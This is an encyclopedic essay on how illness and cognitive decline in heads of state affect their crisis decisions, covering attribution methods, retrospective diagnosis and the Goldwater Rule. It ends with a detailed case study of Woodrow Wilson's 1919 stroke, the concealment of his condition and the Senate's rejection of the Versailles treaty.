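# Illness and cognitive decline in heads of state, and the quality of their decisions in crises

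## How illness affects a leader's judgment, and how that can be known

Kings, presidents and prime ministers have often governed while seriously ill, and some of their illnesses affected the mind. George III of Great Britain had repeated episodes of derangement, and his son ruled as regent for the last nine years of the reign. Christian VII of Denmark–Norway reigned in name while his physician, Johann Friedrich Struensee, ran the state, an arrangement that ended with Struensee's execution in 1772. In the twentieth century, Presidents Ronald Reagan of the United States and Urho Kekkonen of Finland may have developed dementia before they left office. Smith, Bhugra and colleagues (2025) collect these cases in *Mental incapacity in high office* and caution that a psychiatric disorder does not by itself rule out effective leadership.

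Most of the dispute about sick leaders is over whether illness caused their bad decisions. A sick leader who makes a bad decision might have made the same one in good health, since healthy leaders often make bad decisions too. Impairment, a loss of mental function large enough to affect the work of the office, is different from incapacity, a legal or constitutional finding that a leader cannot carry out the office. Many illnesses, including some fatal ones, cause no impairment, and a leader can be impaired for years without anyone making a finding of incapacity.

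### What the common conditions do to the mind

Governing requires several mental abilities, and disease can impair one and spare the rest. Attention keeps a person focused on the matter at hand. Working memory holds a few items in mind while the person compares them. Psychologists use the term "executive function" for planning, changing course and holding back an impulse. Metacognition, the knowledge of one's own thinking, lets people notice when any of these abilities is declining.

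Normal ageing slows thought and reduces working memory from early adulthood onward. Memory for recent events weakens too, as *Neural ageing and synaptic plasticity* explains, while vocabulary and general knowledge mostly survive. Experience makes up for much of the loss. According to *A review of auditory processing and cognitive change during normal ageing*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems peaks at about 20 and then falls steadily, but accumulated knowledge grows, so overall intelligence test scores stay roughly level through most of adult life. The same review finds that differences between individuals widen with age, so age alone is a poor guide to a particular leader's abilities. If ageing does harm a leader's work, it is most likely to do so in a fast-moving crisis of a kind the leader has never faced.

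Doctors diagnose mild cognitive impairment when a person's decline is greater than their age and education would predict but daily life goes on more or less as before. *An Interprofessional Approach to Aural Rehabilitation for Adults with Hearing Loss* describes daily life in this context as managing one's medicines and finances and taking part in family and social activities. These tasks are much less demanding than commanding an army, so a leader could manage them and still be impaired in the work of the office.

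A stroke kills brain tissue suddenly, when a blood vessel is blocked or bursts, and its effects depend on where the tissue dies. Up to 60% of survivors have some cognitive impairment within the first year, from mild to severe, and up to 20% of those with mild impairment recover fully. These figures come from Healio's *AHA* (2023), which summarizes the American Heart Association's scientific statement, *Cognitive Impairment Following Ischemic and Hemorrhagic Stroke* (El Husseini, Katzan and colleagues, 2023). As many as one in three survivors develop dementia within five years, according to the association's *Screening may detect cognitive impairment, dementia early in stroke survivors* (2023). Many survivors avoid lasting impairment, so a stroke in the medical file is a reason to look for impairment but does not prove that a leader has it.

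Vascular cognitive impairment is a loss of mental function caused by strokes or diseased blood vessels in the brain. It can develop gradually without an obvious stroke, when disease narrows the brain's smallest vessels. *The vascular contribution to dementia*, a World Stroke Organization statement, identifies processing speed, attention and executive function as the abilities that suffer most. Patients typically become slow, plan badly and have trouble restraining themselves. *Vascular cognitive impairment and dementia* reports that the damage affects executive function alone in up to 49% of patients. A president with that pattern could reassure visitors by remembering every name in the room and conversing well, despite having lost the ability to weigh options or abandon a failing plan.

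Alzheimer's disease usually impairs memory for recent events first, and planning and restraint tend to fail later. *A longitudinal multi-modal dataset for dementia monitoring and diagnosis* reviews research reporting that speakers with dementia use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, wander from the topic and fall back on empty phrases. According to the same research, even mild dementia can bring apathy and mood swings.

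Some patients cannot tell that they are ill, a condition called anosognosia. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word in 1914 for two stroke patients who seemed unaware that their left sides were paralysed. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* reports that, in severe cases, patients asked to clap may insist that they have clapped. *The neurological implications of metacognition* (Hulbig, 2026) gives a frequency of 10–18% among acute stroke patients with weakness on one side, mostly after damage to the right half of the brain, and of 20–30% in mild cognitive impairment and early Alzheimer's disease. The condition, which comes up again with Woodrow Wilson, undermines any arrangement that relies on sick leaders to step aside, because leaders who have it are sincere when they deny being ill.

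Depression slows thinking and makes it hard to concentrate or decide. Worry and rumination take attention away from work. Depressed people usually know that something is wrong and may underrate themselves, the reverse of anosognosia. Depression is treatable. Like the side effects of medicines, it can cause a reversible decline that resembles early dementia.

Amphetamines delay sleep and raise alertness and confidence for some hours, and users may mistake the confidence for good judgment. Heavy use causes irritability, agitation and sometimes suspicion. Sedatives, including alcohol, slow reactions, interfere with forming new memories and weaken restraint. The neurosurgeon Bert Park studied two leaders who took amphetamines, Anthony Eden and John F. Kennedy. He warns in *Ailing, Aging, Addicted* (1993) that people react differently to the same drug, so proof that a leader took one is not enough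 to show that it affected a decision.

### From symptoms to policy

Rose McDermott, a political scientist now at Brown University, argues in *Presidential Leadership, Illness, and Decision Making* (2007) that illness changes five things in specific and predictable ways: attention, time perspective, cognitive capacity, judgment and emotion. Pain draws attention away from work and toward the body. Fatigue reduces the number of options a person can compare. The effect on time perspective, the weight someone gives to the near future relative to the distant one, is less obvious because standard tests of memory and speed do not measure it. A leader who expects to die within a year may hurry to finish a project, or may stop caring how it turns out.

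That example also shows that "predictable" is too strong a word, because medicine can often predict a leader's symptoms but rarely the policy that follows. A leader who becomes rigid will cling to whatever position he already held, so rigidity has opposite results in a leader bent on war and one bent on peace. McDermott applies the framework to four American presidents: Wilson's stroke and the League of Nations, Franklin Roosevelt's heart disease and the Pacific war, Kennedy's medicines and the 1961 Vienna meeting with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and Richard Nixon's psychological state and the secret bombing of Cambodia. The evidence is uneven across the four, because a stroke has a date and leaves physical signs, while psychological impairment has to be inferred largely from the conduct it is supposed to explain.

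Illness can reach policy by three routes, and only one of them runs through the leader's own thinking.

On that route the leader still decides but reasons worse. All five of McDermott's shifts belong here.

Illness can also lead to decision by proxy, in which the leader is absent or passive and a relative, doctor or aide decides in the leader's name. Estrada (2008), in *New Book by UCSB Scholar Examines Presidential Illness and Decision Making*, points out that many of the people who end up deciding for a sick president were appointed, not elected. Struensee in Denmark is the extreme case. A proxy may be of sound mind and decide sensibly, but lacks authority, and often the information or standing to carry the decisions through.

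Illness can also matter without impairing the leader, because colleagues, voters and foreign adversaries act on what they believe about the leader's health, and they may be wrong. Joe Biden's faltering debate performance in 2024 effectively ended his chances of re-election, although no one had made a medical finding. *Stricken Before Election*, a study of at least six American presidents who had severe health crises before a national vote between 1880 and 2020, suggests that public reaction depended partly on whether people blamed the president for the crisis. Being shot probably improved Theodore Roosevelt's image, whereas many Americans held Donald Trump partly responsible for catching Covid-19.

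Illness can affect a crisis in several ways at once, and each calls for different evidence. A brain scan can provide evidence about how well a leader reasoned, but not about who drafted an order or what a rival government believed when it decided to press its advantage.

### Four attribution questions

Whether illness changed a particular decision comes down to four questions:

1. What is medically documented?
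2. Did the leader's conduct change from before the illness?
3. Did healthy colleagues favour the same choice?
4. Did the decision pass through the leader at all?

Evidence of a leader's illness ranges from autopsies and doctors' notes made at the time, which are strong evidence, to a diplomat's impression that the president looked tired. Even strong evidence of a disease may not show a loss of function. For example, a leader may certainly have had kidney failure without any evidence that it affected a treaty.

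One way to detect change over time is to compare a leader's writing from before, during and after an illness. *The acute mania of King George III* (Rentoumi, Peters and colleagues, 2017) compared 31 letters that the king wrote to senior politicians during his mania of 1788–89 with 21 from the preceding months and 37 from the months after. A computer measured 29 features of each letter, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. Because stress or the time of year might also alter a man's prose, the researchers added letters from 1780–81, when the American war was reaching its crisis, and letters from different seasons of healthy years. The king's language during the mania differed clearly, in ways that seemed particular to the illness. Another study, described in *An Empirical Analysis of Popular Press Claims Regarding Linguistic Change*, used a second leader as the control. Over his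 presidency, Reagan used more filler words and vague nouns and less varied language in his unscripted answers at news conferences, while his successor, George H. W. Bush, showed no such trend.

Both designs are much better than comparing one good speech with one bad one, but they measure language, and neither study tested decisions. A king who writes odd sentences can still approve a sensible appointment.

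Before-and-after comparisons are also hard to interpret when illness exaggerates traits a leader already had. Park argues that long-standing high blood pressure did this to three leaders, making Stalin more paranoid, Wilson more self-righteous and Churchill more egocentric. If vascular disease usually works this way, its effects will resemble the leader's ordinary character, and a historian who wants to deny that illness had any influence can find earlier examples of the same behaviour.

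When a leader's character does not settle whether illness affected a decision, the views of healthy colleagues can help. Roosevelt first endorsed Admiral Chester Nimitz's plan for the Pacific war, then switched to General Douglas MacArthur's, which led to a particularly bloody series of island campaigns. McDermott connects the choice with Roosevelt's heart disease. But MacArthur himself wanted the plan, and a healthy president could have chosen it for the reasons he gave. The change of mind suggests that illness may have played a part, but the evidence would be stronger if every senior commander had advised against the plan.

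Historians can use documents to help establish whether a leader took part in a decision. They can check who drafted the order, who was in the room, and whether the signature or marginal notes are genuine. If the leader never saw the matter, the quality of their reasoning did not affect the decision.

The case that illness affected a leader's judgment is strong when a documented loss of function comes just before an abrupt change of conduct, and the leader personally insists on the new course over colleagues' objections. Few historical cases meet all of these conditions. Even then, the illness may not have changed the outcome. Napoleon was in pain on 17 June 1815, the day before Waterloo; he slept late and lost contact with the Prussian army. Park reviews the proposed ailments, chiefly haemorrhoids and a diseased bladder, and concludes that Wellington's better generalship is enough to explain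 the defeat.

### The weakness of diagnosis from a distance

When a patient is dead, historians and doctors rely on retrospective diagnosis, working from documents, film or testimony instead of an examination. The results are unstable. *Caligula*, a review of the Roman emperor's supposed conditions, lists eleven, from epilepsy and lead poisoning to schizophrenia. Frédéric Chopin has received five diagnoses for his lungs and five for his mind since 1899. Muramoto (2014), in *Retrospective diagnosis of a famous historical figure*, reports that critics complain these diagnoses followed advances in medical research, not new evidence about Chopin.

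The case of George III shows how widely a wrong diagnosis can be accepted. In 1966 Ida Macalpine and Richard Hunter attributed his derangement to porphyria, an inherited disorder of metabolism, and doctors and historians came to accept this widely. Even Park, who is scathing about careless work in his field, recommended Macalpine's method as a model. Timothy Peters and colleagues later reviewed the king's medical records and found the evidence for porphyria insubstantial and its interpretation seriously flawed. Park also proposed in his first book that Hitler had epilepsy, then cast doubt on that diagnosis in his second.

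Muramoto defends a limited form of retrospective diagnosis. He argues that all diagnosis, even in a clinic, is a judgment of probability from incomplete information, so the lack of a final test is no reason to give up. He advises naming the syndrome, meaning the pattern of symptoms, and leaving the underlying disease open unless there is good reason to specify it. This loses very little in the study of leaders, because historians of a crisis need to know whether a prime minister could follow an argument for an hour, but usually don't need to know which disease caused the trouble.

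No diagnostic method can correct the biases in the sources. People look for illness behind disasters but seldom behind the successes of equally sick leaders, so the collected cases make illness look more harmful than it may have been. Memoirs are unreliable because the people who saw the leader daily were often the ones who hid the illness or governed in the leader's place, and they have reason to write that the leader was in command throughout. Rivals have reason to write that the leader was not. Doctors are not neutral either, and a single doctor's account can dominate the record. For Churchill's decline, Park depends mainly on the diary of Lord Moran, Churchill's physician.

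Some records have also gone missing or never existed. Kennedy's family and staff concealed his dependence on steroids and his Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands. Ray Stannard Baker knew of Wilson's high blood pressure and diseased brain arteries but left them out of his multivolume biography of Wilson. The historian Arthur Link describes the omission in his foreword to Park's book and thinks Baker may have considered the subject in bad taste.

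### The Goldwater Rule

American psychiatrists have imposed on themselves another obstacle to assessing living leaders. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* sent a questionnaire to 12,356 psychiatrists, asking whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the office. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 answered no, 657 answered yes, and 571 said they did not know enough about him. The magazine's cover announced the 1,189 without mentioning that they were fewer than one in ten of the psychiatrists surveyed. Some respondents called Goldwater "paranoid" or a "dangerous lunatic" without having met him. He sued for libel and won $1 in compensation and $75,000 in punitive damages.

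The American Psychiatric Association responded in 1973 with Section 7.3 of its ethics code, known as the Goldwater Rule. Under the rule, it is unethical for psychiatrists to offer a professional opinion about a public figure unless they have examined that person and been authorised to speak. They may still explain mental illness to the public in general terms. The rule binds only the association's members; Psychiatric News' *Psychoanalytic Association Clarifies Position on Goldwater Rule Equivalent* notes that other professions may set their own standards.

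Defenders of the Goldwater Rule argue that diagnosis requires an examination, and that the public will give a guess based on television appearances more weight than it deserves if it comes from a psychiatrist. A partisan guess can harm the person and discredit the profession. The defenders' strongest example is the *Fact* survey.

Kroll and Pouncey (2016) make the main case against the rule in *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule*. They point out that psychiatrists diagnose people they have never met for insurers and in malpractice suits, and that the association does not object. Interviews are also fallible, because patients conceal and distort. Kroll and Pouncey consider the rule sound etiquette but deny that it belongs in an ethics code, where it can silence a psychiatrist who sees a real danger. They also note that its supporters apply it selectively. In 1991 the psychiatrist Jerrold Post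 told an open congressional hearing that Saddam Hussein had "malignant narcissism", relying on biographies and interviews with people who knew him. Richard Friedman, a psychiatrist who defended the rule for American politicians, thought Post was justified.

An insurer's reviewer reads notes by clinicians who examined the patient. A psychiatrist watching a press conference has no such notes, which weakens the comparison with insurance work. The objection that interviews are fallible is stronger, especially for anosognosia, in which patients are unaware of their own illness. A patient's own account may then be the least reliable evidence available, and the testimony of colleagues may be worth more.

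The scope of the rule is disputed. *Interpreting the Goldwater Rule* (Martin-Joy, 2017) shows that the association has read it narrowly, as a limit on comment to the media. In 1976 a task force saw no ethical bar to studies of the dead, except perhaps the recently dead whose relatives might suffer, and in 1983 the association's ethics committee approved court testimony based on records alone. In 2017 the committee also accepted the profiling of public figures for national security officials, but called publicly available information an insufficient basis for it. *Donald Trump is Mentally Unfit and Should be Removed from Office* (MindSite News, 2026) reports that thirty-six clinicians decided the rule should be set aside temporarily in Trump's case. The rule leaves most of the attribution questions open to anyone, since comparing a leader's speeches across ten years or finding out who drafted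 an order requires no medical licence. It does affect the medical question, for which the best evidence about a living leader is usually in files that only the leader can release.

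## Woodrow Wilson after his stroke, 1919–1921

In September 1919 Woodrow Wilson toured the United States by train to campaign for the Treaty of Versailles. The treaty ended the war with Germany and set up the League of Nations, an association of states meant to prevent another such war. Wilson had negotiated it in Paris, but the United States could join only if two thirds of the senators voting consented, and many Republicans objected to parts of it. He travelled 8,000 miles in three weeks and had blinding headaches (Klein, 2025, *The Stroke That Secretly Paralyzed a President*). After speaking at Pueblo, Colorado, on 25 September, he fell ill and abandoned the tour. On 2 October a stroke paralysed his left side. He remained president for another seventeen months, during which the Senate twice rejected the treaty.

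Historians know far more about Wilson's illness than his contemporaries did. His physician, Cary Grayson, kept medical records that Grayson's family withheld until about 1990, as Krattenmaker reported in Princeton's alumni magazine in 1991.

### From Pueblo to the stroke

Grayson, a navy doctor and close friend of the president, was on the train. Grayson (1919), in *Woodrow Wilson Stroke*, describes finding a little saliva on Wilson's pillow one morning. The left side of Wilson's face looked flattened, but too slightly for Grayson to be certain, and when he looked again later the droop had gone. Grayson insisted on returning to Washington at once. Wilson "strenuously resisted", saying it was a matter of conscience to do his duty.

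The neurologist Francis Dercum, who heard the story from Grayson a week later, dated the episode to 25 September. The morning of the 26th, after the Pueblo speech, is more likely because the tour ended that day. Park interprets the episode as a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can be a warning of a stroke. Wilson's wife, Edith, and his private secretary, Joseph Tumulty, later also remembered temporary paralysis of his left arm, which Grayson did not record.

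Wilson seemed to improve in Washington. On 1 October he took a short walk and watched a film in the evening, though Grayson noticed him wiping the left side of his mouth. The next morning his left leg was numb and weak, and he sank to the floor when he tried to cross the room. Dercum (1919), in *Dr. Dercum's Memoranda*, records that the weakness spread slowly to the arm and face and that Wilson never lost consciousness. Dercum came from Philadelphia and examined him at the White House at about half past four that afternoon. The left arm and leg were completely limp, most of the left side had lost feeling, and both eyes were turned to the right. He concluded that a clot had probably blocked the middle cerebral artery, which supplies much of the right half of the brain. The slow onset and lack of coma made a haemorrhage unlikely.

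The two doctors differed slightly about Wilson's mind. Grayson wrote that the president was "in full command of all of his faculties" and spoke without hesitation. Dercum found him somewhat sleepy and thought he answered "a trifle slowly", though always to the point. Dercum came back on 4, 11 and 18 October, and each time he judged Wilson's speech and mental faculties sound. But he tested movement, sensation, reflexes and vision, and judged Wilson's mind from his answers to questions. Neither doctor recorded any test of planning or judgment. On 18 October, when Dercum mentioned the abdominal muscles, Wilson smiled and called them "abominable". The pun shows that he still had his language and his humour. A stroke in the right half of the brain usually spares both, but it can damage attention and emotional control.

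A stroke on the right side of the brain can also cause anosognosia, an unawareness of one's own impairment, which would help to explain why Wilson thought himself fit to govern. But he evidently knew that he could not move his left leg at will. According to Dercum's notes, when the head nurse told Dercum on 11 October that Wilson had moved the leg, Wilson interrupted to say that the movement was "purely mechanical". He could still have been unaware of a change in his judgment, and he later hoped for a third term. *Woodrow Wilson's hidden stroke of 1919* (Menger, Storey and colleagues, 2015) reports that the people around him also hid the severity of the stroke from him, which may explain some of his ignorance.

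### What the doctors told the public

By 4 October Dercum could see that the paralysis would not clear up quickly. Grayson wrote that all the consultants then wanted to publish a full statement but held back because of the wishes of a person whose name he left blank. Further down the page he named Mrs Wilson, writing that she was "absolutely opposed" to anything beyond general statements. Dercum's memorandum, dated 20 October, attributes the decision to Grayson alone.

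The first bulletin called Wilson "a very sick man" and gave no diagnosis. Later ones cited nervous exhaustion, and newspapers used the medical term, neurasthenia. Doctors of the period used it for people who had supposedly exhausted their "nervous energy" through mental overwork. Lockhart and Satya-Murti, in *"Neurasthenia" and the concealment of Woodrow Wilson's strokes*, explain that it made a good cover story because the symptoms were so vague that almost anything fitted, the cure was rest, and the public associated it with hard-working men. Grayson can hardly have believed that Wilson had neurasthenia. Park points out that, according to textbooks of the day, the diagnosis did not apply when the brain itself was diseased, and Dercum was an authority on the condition.

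The truth about Wilson's condition leaked anyway, mixed with errors. On 12 October a newspaper published a letter in which George Moses, a Republican senator, wrote that Wilson had suffered "some kind of a cerebral lesion" and would never again be a force in anything. The Boston Herald's *Sen. Moses Says Wilson Had Cerebral Lesion but "May Live"* (1919) was closer to the facts than any White House bulletin. In February 1920 Hugh Young, a urologist who had treated Wilson, told a Baltimore paper the diagnosis. Wilson was furious, according to press reports that Dercum enclosed in *Public Diagnosis Vexes President* (1920).

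### Governing from the sickroom

On 6 October Robert Lansing, the secretary of state, called the cabinet together without the president's approval. In *How Woodrow Wilson's Hidden Illness Left America with no President*, Conner describes this as unprecedented. Lansing raised the clause of the Constitution under which the vice president takes over if the president cannot discharge his duties. He asked Grayson, Wilson's doctor, what was wrong, how long it would last and whether Wilson's mind was clear. Grayson replied that it was "not only clear but very active", and that Wilson was annoyed to learn of the meeting and wanted to know who had authorised it. Grayson refused to sign a statement of disability, and the discussion ended.

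Grayson had several reasons to refuse. He owed his patient confidentiality, and Wilson's wife opposed disclosure. He also owed his career to Wilson. Menger and colleagues note that he rose from lieutenant to rear admiral in 1916, skipping three ranks. The Constitution did not specify who should decide that a president was unable to serve, a gap that Congress and the states tried to close only with the Twenty-Fifth Amendment in 1967. Vice President Thomas Marshall, who was not close to Wilson, dreaded taking over. Grayson may have thought his answer true, since Wilson could talk sensibly. But he did not act as if he trusted Wilson's mind with work. Lansing reported that Grayson did not want the president to receive questions "which require constructive thought", a remark quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval physicians service presidents and congress*.

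Edith Wilson screened her husband's mail and official papers, and cabinet members had to put their business to him as yes-or-no questions. She read documents to him and wrote his instructions in the margins. She later claimed that the only decision she made about public affairs was which matters were important enough to bring to him.

Historians disagree about how to describe Edith Wilson's role. John Milton Cooper, a biographer of Wilson and a co-author of the Menger paper, told Klein that she was "an acting president" almost by default, because controlling access to a president gives a person a share of the office. *The end of the Wilson administration* calls it a myth that she ran the presidency, and places the power with Tumulty, who oversaw the executive office, and with the heads of departments. The two views are compatible. She decided very little policy, but an issue she held back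 did not get a presidential decision.

Edith Wilson gave a medical explanation for her conduct. In her memoir, she wrote that Dercum warned her that every new anxiety she brought her husband would be like turning a knife in an open wound, but advised against his resignation because the fight for the League was keeping him alive. No doctor's note supports the advice against resignation, which conveniently excuses her conduct. Her account of that advice also fits badly with Grayson persuading Wilson to resign in January 1920. *The end of the Wilson administration* reports that she blocked the plan.

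Some government business went ahead without Wilson. In October 1919 a veto of the Volstead Act, which enforced the national ban on alcohol, went to Congress in his name. Menger and colleagues report that Tumulty wrote it with the secretary of agriculture, David Houston, at Edith Wilson's urging and without Wilson's consent. This was a clear case of decision by proxy, although the veto matched Wilson's known opinions and Congress overrode it. The attorney general, A. Mitchell Palmer, obtained an injunction against a national coal strike in November and raided Communist organisations across the country in January 1920. It is doubtful that Wilson knew of the raids.

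Other business stalled too. Park lists a dispute with Britain over a ship, Italy's claims on the Adriatic, a treaty with Turkey, policy towards Mexico and several diplomatic appointments. On 18 December Tumulty sent in a list of pending matters, most of which received no reply.

Lansing continued to convene the cabinet, more than twenty times by Park's count, until Wilson forced him out in February 1920. Wilson accused him of calling the meetings without authority or the president's knowledge. Wilson's claim that he didn't know is hard to accept, because Lansing had told Tumulty and Grayson about the meetings and had referred to them in letters to Wilson. If Grayson spoke truthfully on 6 October, Wilson had also known about the first meeting within hours or days. Either Wilson had forgotten, or he wanted a pretext for removing Lansing, or Grayson had misled the cabinet.

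Illness does not fully explain why Wilson dismissed Lansing. The two had disagreed since Paris, and *The Peace Negotiations*, Lansing's own account, quotes the letter in which Wilson complained of his reluctance there and asked for someone "whose mind would more willingly go along with mine". A healthy Wilson might well have replaced him, but probably would not have published their correspondence, which damaged Wilson's own side a month before the second treaty vote. Ray Stannard Baker, Wilson's press aide in Paris, called it "the petulant and irritable act of a sick man".

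Wilson did not meet his cabinet until 14 April 1920, more than six months after the stroke. Grayson (1920) recalls in *Cary T. Grayson Diary* that he suggested limiting the meeting to one hour and arranged to walk in when the hour was up to signal that it should end.

### The senators at the bedside

During this seclusion, two senators used a crisis with Mexico as a pretext to assess the president's condition for themselves. Kidnappers had seized William Jenkins, an American consular agent at Puebla, and released him for a ransom. The Mexican government then arrested him on suspicion of staging the kidnapping. Albert Fall, a Republican from New Mexico, introduced a resolution asking Wilson to break off relations, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee sent Fall and Gilbert Hitchcock, the Democratic leader, to ask what the president wanted done.

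Grayson saw the senators' request to see Wilson as a trap, and he wrote gleefully about escaping it. In *Fall and Hitchcock Interview with the President on the Peace Treaty* (1919), he says the Republicans expected a refusal, which they could have presented as proof that Wilson was incapable. Grayson stayed noncommittal in public but told Wilson all about the proposal. When the senators asked for an appointment and offered to wait until Monday, he told them to come at half past two that afternoon, 5 December. When Fall asked how long they could stay, Grayson let him decide, and they stayed for more than forty-five minutes.

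Wilson ordered every electric light in the room turned on for the visit by Senators Hitchcock and Fall. He lay in bed with his shoulders on pillows and shook hands with both men. *President Wilson, Mind Alert, Jokes With Hitchcock and Fall* (Fox, 1919), a newspaper report based on the senators' later accounts, says he wore a brown sweater that left both arms free. Klein writes that a blanket hid his paralysed left side and that papers were stacked within reach of his good right hand. *The last days of Woodrow Wilson* (Doherty, 2024) also places his left arm under the covers. Wilson discussed Mexico in detail and joked that Senator Moses would be reassured by his condition, or perhaps disappointed. During the meeting, Grayson came in with news from the State Department that Jenkins was free.

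Fall, a political enemy with no motive to flatter Wilson, told reporters that the president was mentally alert and fully able to judge the Mexican question, and the rumours collapsed. A columnist in *Men and Matters* (1919) enjoyed the embarrassment of Washington hostesses who had been certain that the president never received the king of the Belgians.

Wilson passed a direct test of fitness before a hostile examiner nine weeks after the stroke. He knew the subject in advance and had time to prepare, and the visit mainly required language and humour, which the stroke had spared. He did not have to weigh options or give up a position he had taken, and Jenkins's release meant he did not have to decide anything about Mexico.

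The rumours also made the test easier for Wilson to pass. People had said that he was insane, speechless or paralysed on the right side, so his coherent speech and firm right handshake seemed to refute all of it, although he was in fact paralysed on the left. Even his best remark repeated a point he had made before. When Hitchcock asked about the peace treaty, Wilson answered that the responsibility now lay on "other shoulders". The columnist noticed that he had already made this point to an earlier caller, comparing the treaty to an infant that the Senate had taken from his doorstep.

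His conduct outside that room looked worse. On 29 November he had declined to see Hitchcock about the treaty, though Grayson saw no medical reason to refuse. On 17 December he proposed to challenge the senators who opposed him to resign and stand for re-election on the issue. Park notes that the scheme had no precedent. It also required his opponents' agreement, which they had no reason to give.

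### The treaty votes

Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had attached fourteen reservations to the treaty. The most important concerned Article 10 of the League's Covenant, in which members promised to defend one another's territory. Under Lodge's reservation, the United States had no such obligation unless Congress accepted it in each case. Wilson argued that this nullified the treaty.

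The Senate was split into roughly three groups. Most Democrats followed Wilson, most Republicans would accept the treaty with reservations, some of them mild, and about a dozen "irreconcilables" rejected it in any form. On 19 November 1919, the treaty with Lodge's reservations failed 39 to 55 because Wilson's Democrats joined the irreconcilables in voting against it. The treaty without reservations then failed 38 to 53.

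On 19 March 1920 the Senate voted again on a version of the treaty with reservations, with 49 in favour and 35 against. The treaty needed a two-thirds majority, so it would have passed if seven of the opponents had changed sides. Twenty-three of the opponents were Democrats, and another 21 Democrats had defied Wilson to vote in favour. Wilson could very probably have persuaded seven more to support it, but he urged them to vote against it in a letter to Hitchcock, which Park says Wilson revised himself.

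The vote count shows that Wilson's refusal was enough to defeat the treaty in March. If seven senators had voted differently, the United States might still not have joined the League, because a president can decline to complete a treaty that the Senate has approved, and Wilson might have declined. Whether the country would have joined therefore depends on why he refused.

### Brain damage or character

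Edwin Weinstein, a neurologist, argued in a 1981 biography that Wilson had suffered a series of strokes, beginning in 1896, that shaped his behaviour long before 1919. Arthur Link, who edited Wilson's papers for more than thirty years, came to share this view. After reading Grayson's records, he told Krattenmaker that the disease had caused "disorientation, confusion, memory loss, intransigence" just as Wilson was beginning talks with moderate Republicans. Link believed that Wilson, who had bargained ably in Paris, would otherwise have found a compromise, since the country favoured the League and the moderates' objections were small.

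Park reports that earlier in 1919 Wilson had agreed to amend the Covenant to let members withdraw and to protect the Monroe Doctrine, the American claim to keep European powers out of the western hemisphere. By August he was making odd mistakes. In a three-hour meeting with the Foreign Relations Committee on the 19th, he made at least sixteen errors or self-contradictions, some about documents he possessed and some about the treaty itself. After the stroke he wept at a flattering speech and had outbursts at critics. In early 1920 he accepted in principle a reservation to Article 10 drafted by former president William Howard Taft that hardly differed from the opposition's, yet he swore to see the treaty and Lodge "in Hades" before accepting a reservation under Lodge's name. This is the most telling of Park's examples, because Wilson was objecting to the name rather than the substance.

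Park also uses modern disability rating guides to estimate Wilson's impairment at 15 to 45 per cent in the summer of 1919 and well above 50 per cent after the stroke. These estimates deserve little weight, because the guides are meant for doctors who can examine the patient.

Alexander and Juliette George explained the same refusal without reference to a stroke. In *Woodrow Wilson and Colonel House* (1956), they argued that growing up under a demanding father left Wilson needing to dominate any field he had made his own and unable to yield there. Their best evidence came from his years as president of Princeton University. Lynn recounts in *The Hidden Agony of Woodrow Wilson* how Wilson proposed in December 1906 to abolish the students' exclusive eating clubs and house everyone in residential quadrangles, without preparing the faculty or the alumni. When friends urged him to meet his critics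 halfway, he burst out, "The Truth is no invalid!" The faculty backed him by 80 votes to 23, but the alumni rebelled and the trustees withdrew their approval. Wilson set out to take his case to the country. A second fight, over where to build the graduate school, ended with his departure in 1910. Much the same happened in 1919, when he appealed to the public over the heads of the Senate and lost.

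But Lynn also attributes Wilson's ruthlessness at Princeton to illness. In May 1906 Wilson woke up blind in his left eye, and Lynn, like Weinstein, counts this among his strokes. If that is right, the Georges' best example of how Wilson behaved when healthy is an early symptom, and historians lose their baseline for judging his later behavior. The dispute over the League therefore depends on whether strokes caused the problems with his eye and arm more than a decade earlier.

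Michael Marmor, an ophthalmologist, reviewed the evidence in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1982 and doubted that it showed Wilson had any strokes before 1919. His doubts are reasonable. Wilson's blindness came from bleeding in the retina, which is a sign of dangerous blood pressure but is not damage to the brain. In 1896 Wilson, who wrote constantly, had pain in his right arm and numb fingers, but within weeks he was cycling an average of 33 miles a day around Britain. Pain is rarely the main symptom of a stroke, and a strained nerve would explain it as well. Menger and colleagues list strokes in 1896, 1906 and 1913 but concede that some historians question them because there are few documents.

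The theory of early strokes is also hard to reconcile with Wilson's first term as president, which was one of the most productive of any and included the creation of the Federal Reserve. Damage that made him unable to compromise at Princeton in 1907 would have to have healed by 1913. Lynn accepts this and calls the effects temporary. Link argued similarly against the Georges that a character flaw should show all the time, whereas Wilson's quarrels were rare. Neither side can easily explain why Wilson compromised in some years and refused to in others. A simpler explanation is that he compromised over means and with people he respected, but refused to when he thought a principle was at stake or hated his opponent. He certainly hated Lodge, and in December 1916 had refused to attend a church function because Lodge would be there.

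Link, Weinstein and Park did not work independently of one another. Link adopted Weinstein's account and appointed Park to the advisory committee of the Wilson papers. He also told Krattenmaker that Wilson was among the most endearing people he had met in history, so he may have preferred to blame Wilson's conduct on a diseased artery rather than on bad character. This does not make them wrong, and the Grayson records proved them right about October 1919.

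Of the four attribution questions, the medical one can be answered firmly for the months after the stroke but only weakly for the years before. Wilson took part in the decision to refuse a compromise rather than leaving it to a proxy. His healthy colleagues mostly disagreed with him. Lansing urged a deal with the mild reservationists in August, and Hitchcock pleaded for one the day before the November vote. Tumulty tried in January, but Edith Wilson told him that the president "does not like being told a thing twice".

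The evidence that the stroke changed Wilson's conduct is mixed. On 25 June 1919, before he left Paris, Wilson cabled Tumulty that adopting the treaty with reservations would put the United States as clearly out of the concert of nations as rejecting it. He had therefore reached his final position three months before the stroke. Park would reply that the disease was already affecting Wilson by then, but he also concludes that Wilson was still an effective negotiator throughout the Paris conference, so he cannot attribute much of the June cable to illness.

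The stroke therefore probably did not cause Wilson's refusal, but it removed the influences that might have weakened it. A healthy president would have spent the winter meeting senators, counting votes and hearing bad news from people he trusted. Such work had got Wilson's bills through Congress in 1913, but from October 1919 he did almost none of it. Menger and colleagues, including Cooper, make a similarly limited claim when they write that the United States stayed out of the League partly for want of Wilson's voice. Even a healthy Wilson might have failed, since Lodge had designed the reservations expecting him to reject them and could have asked for more.

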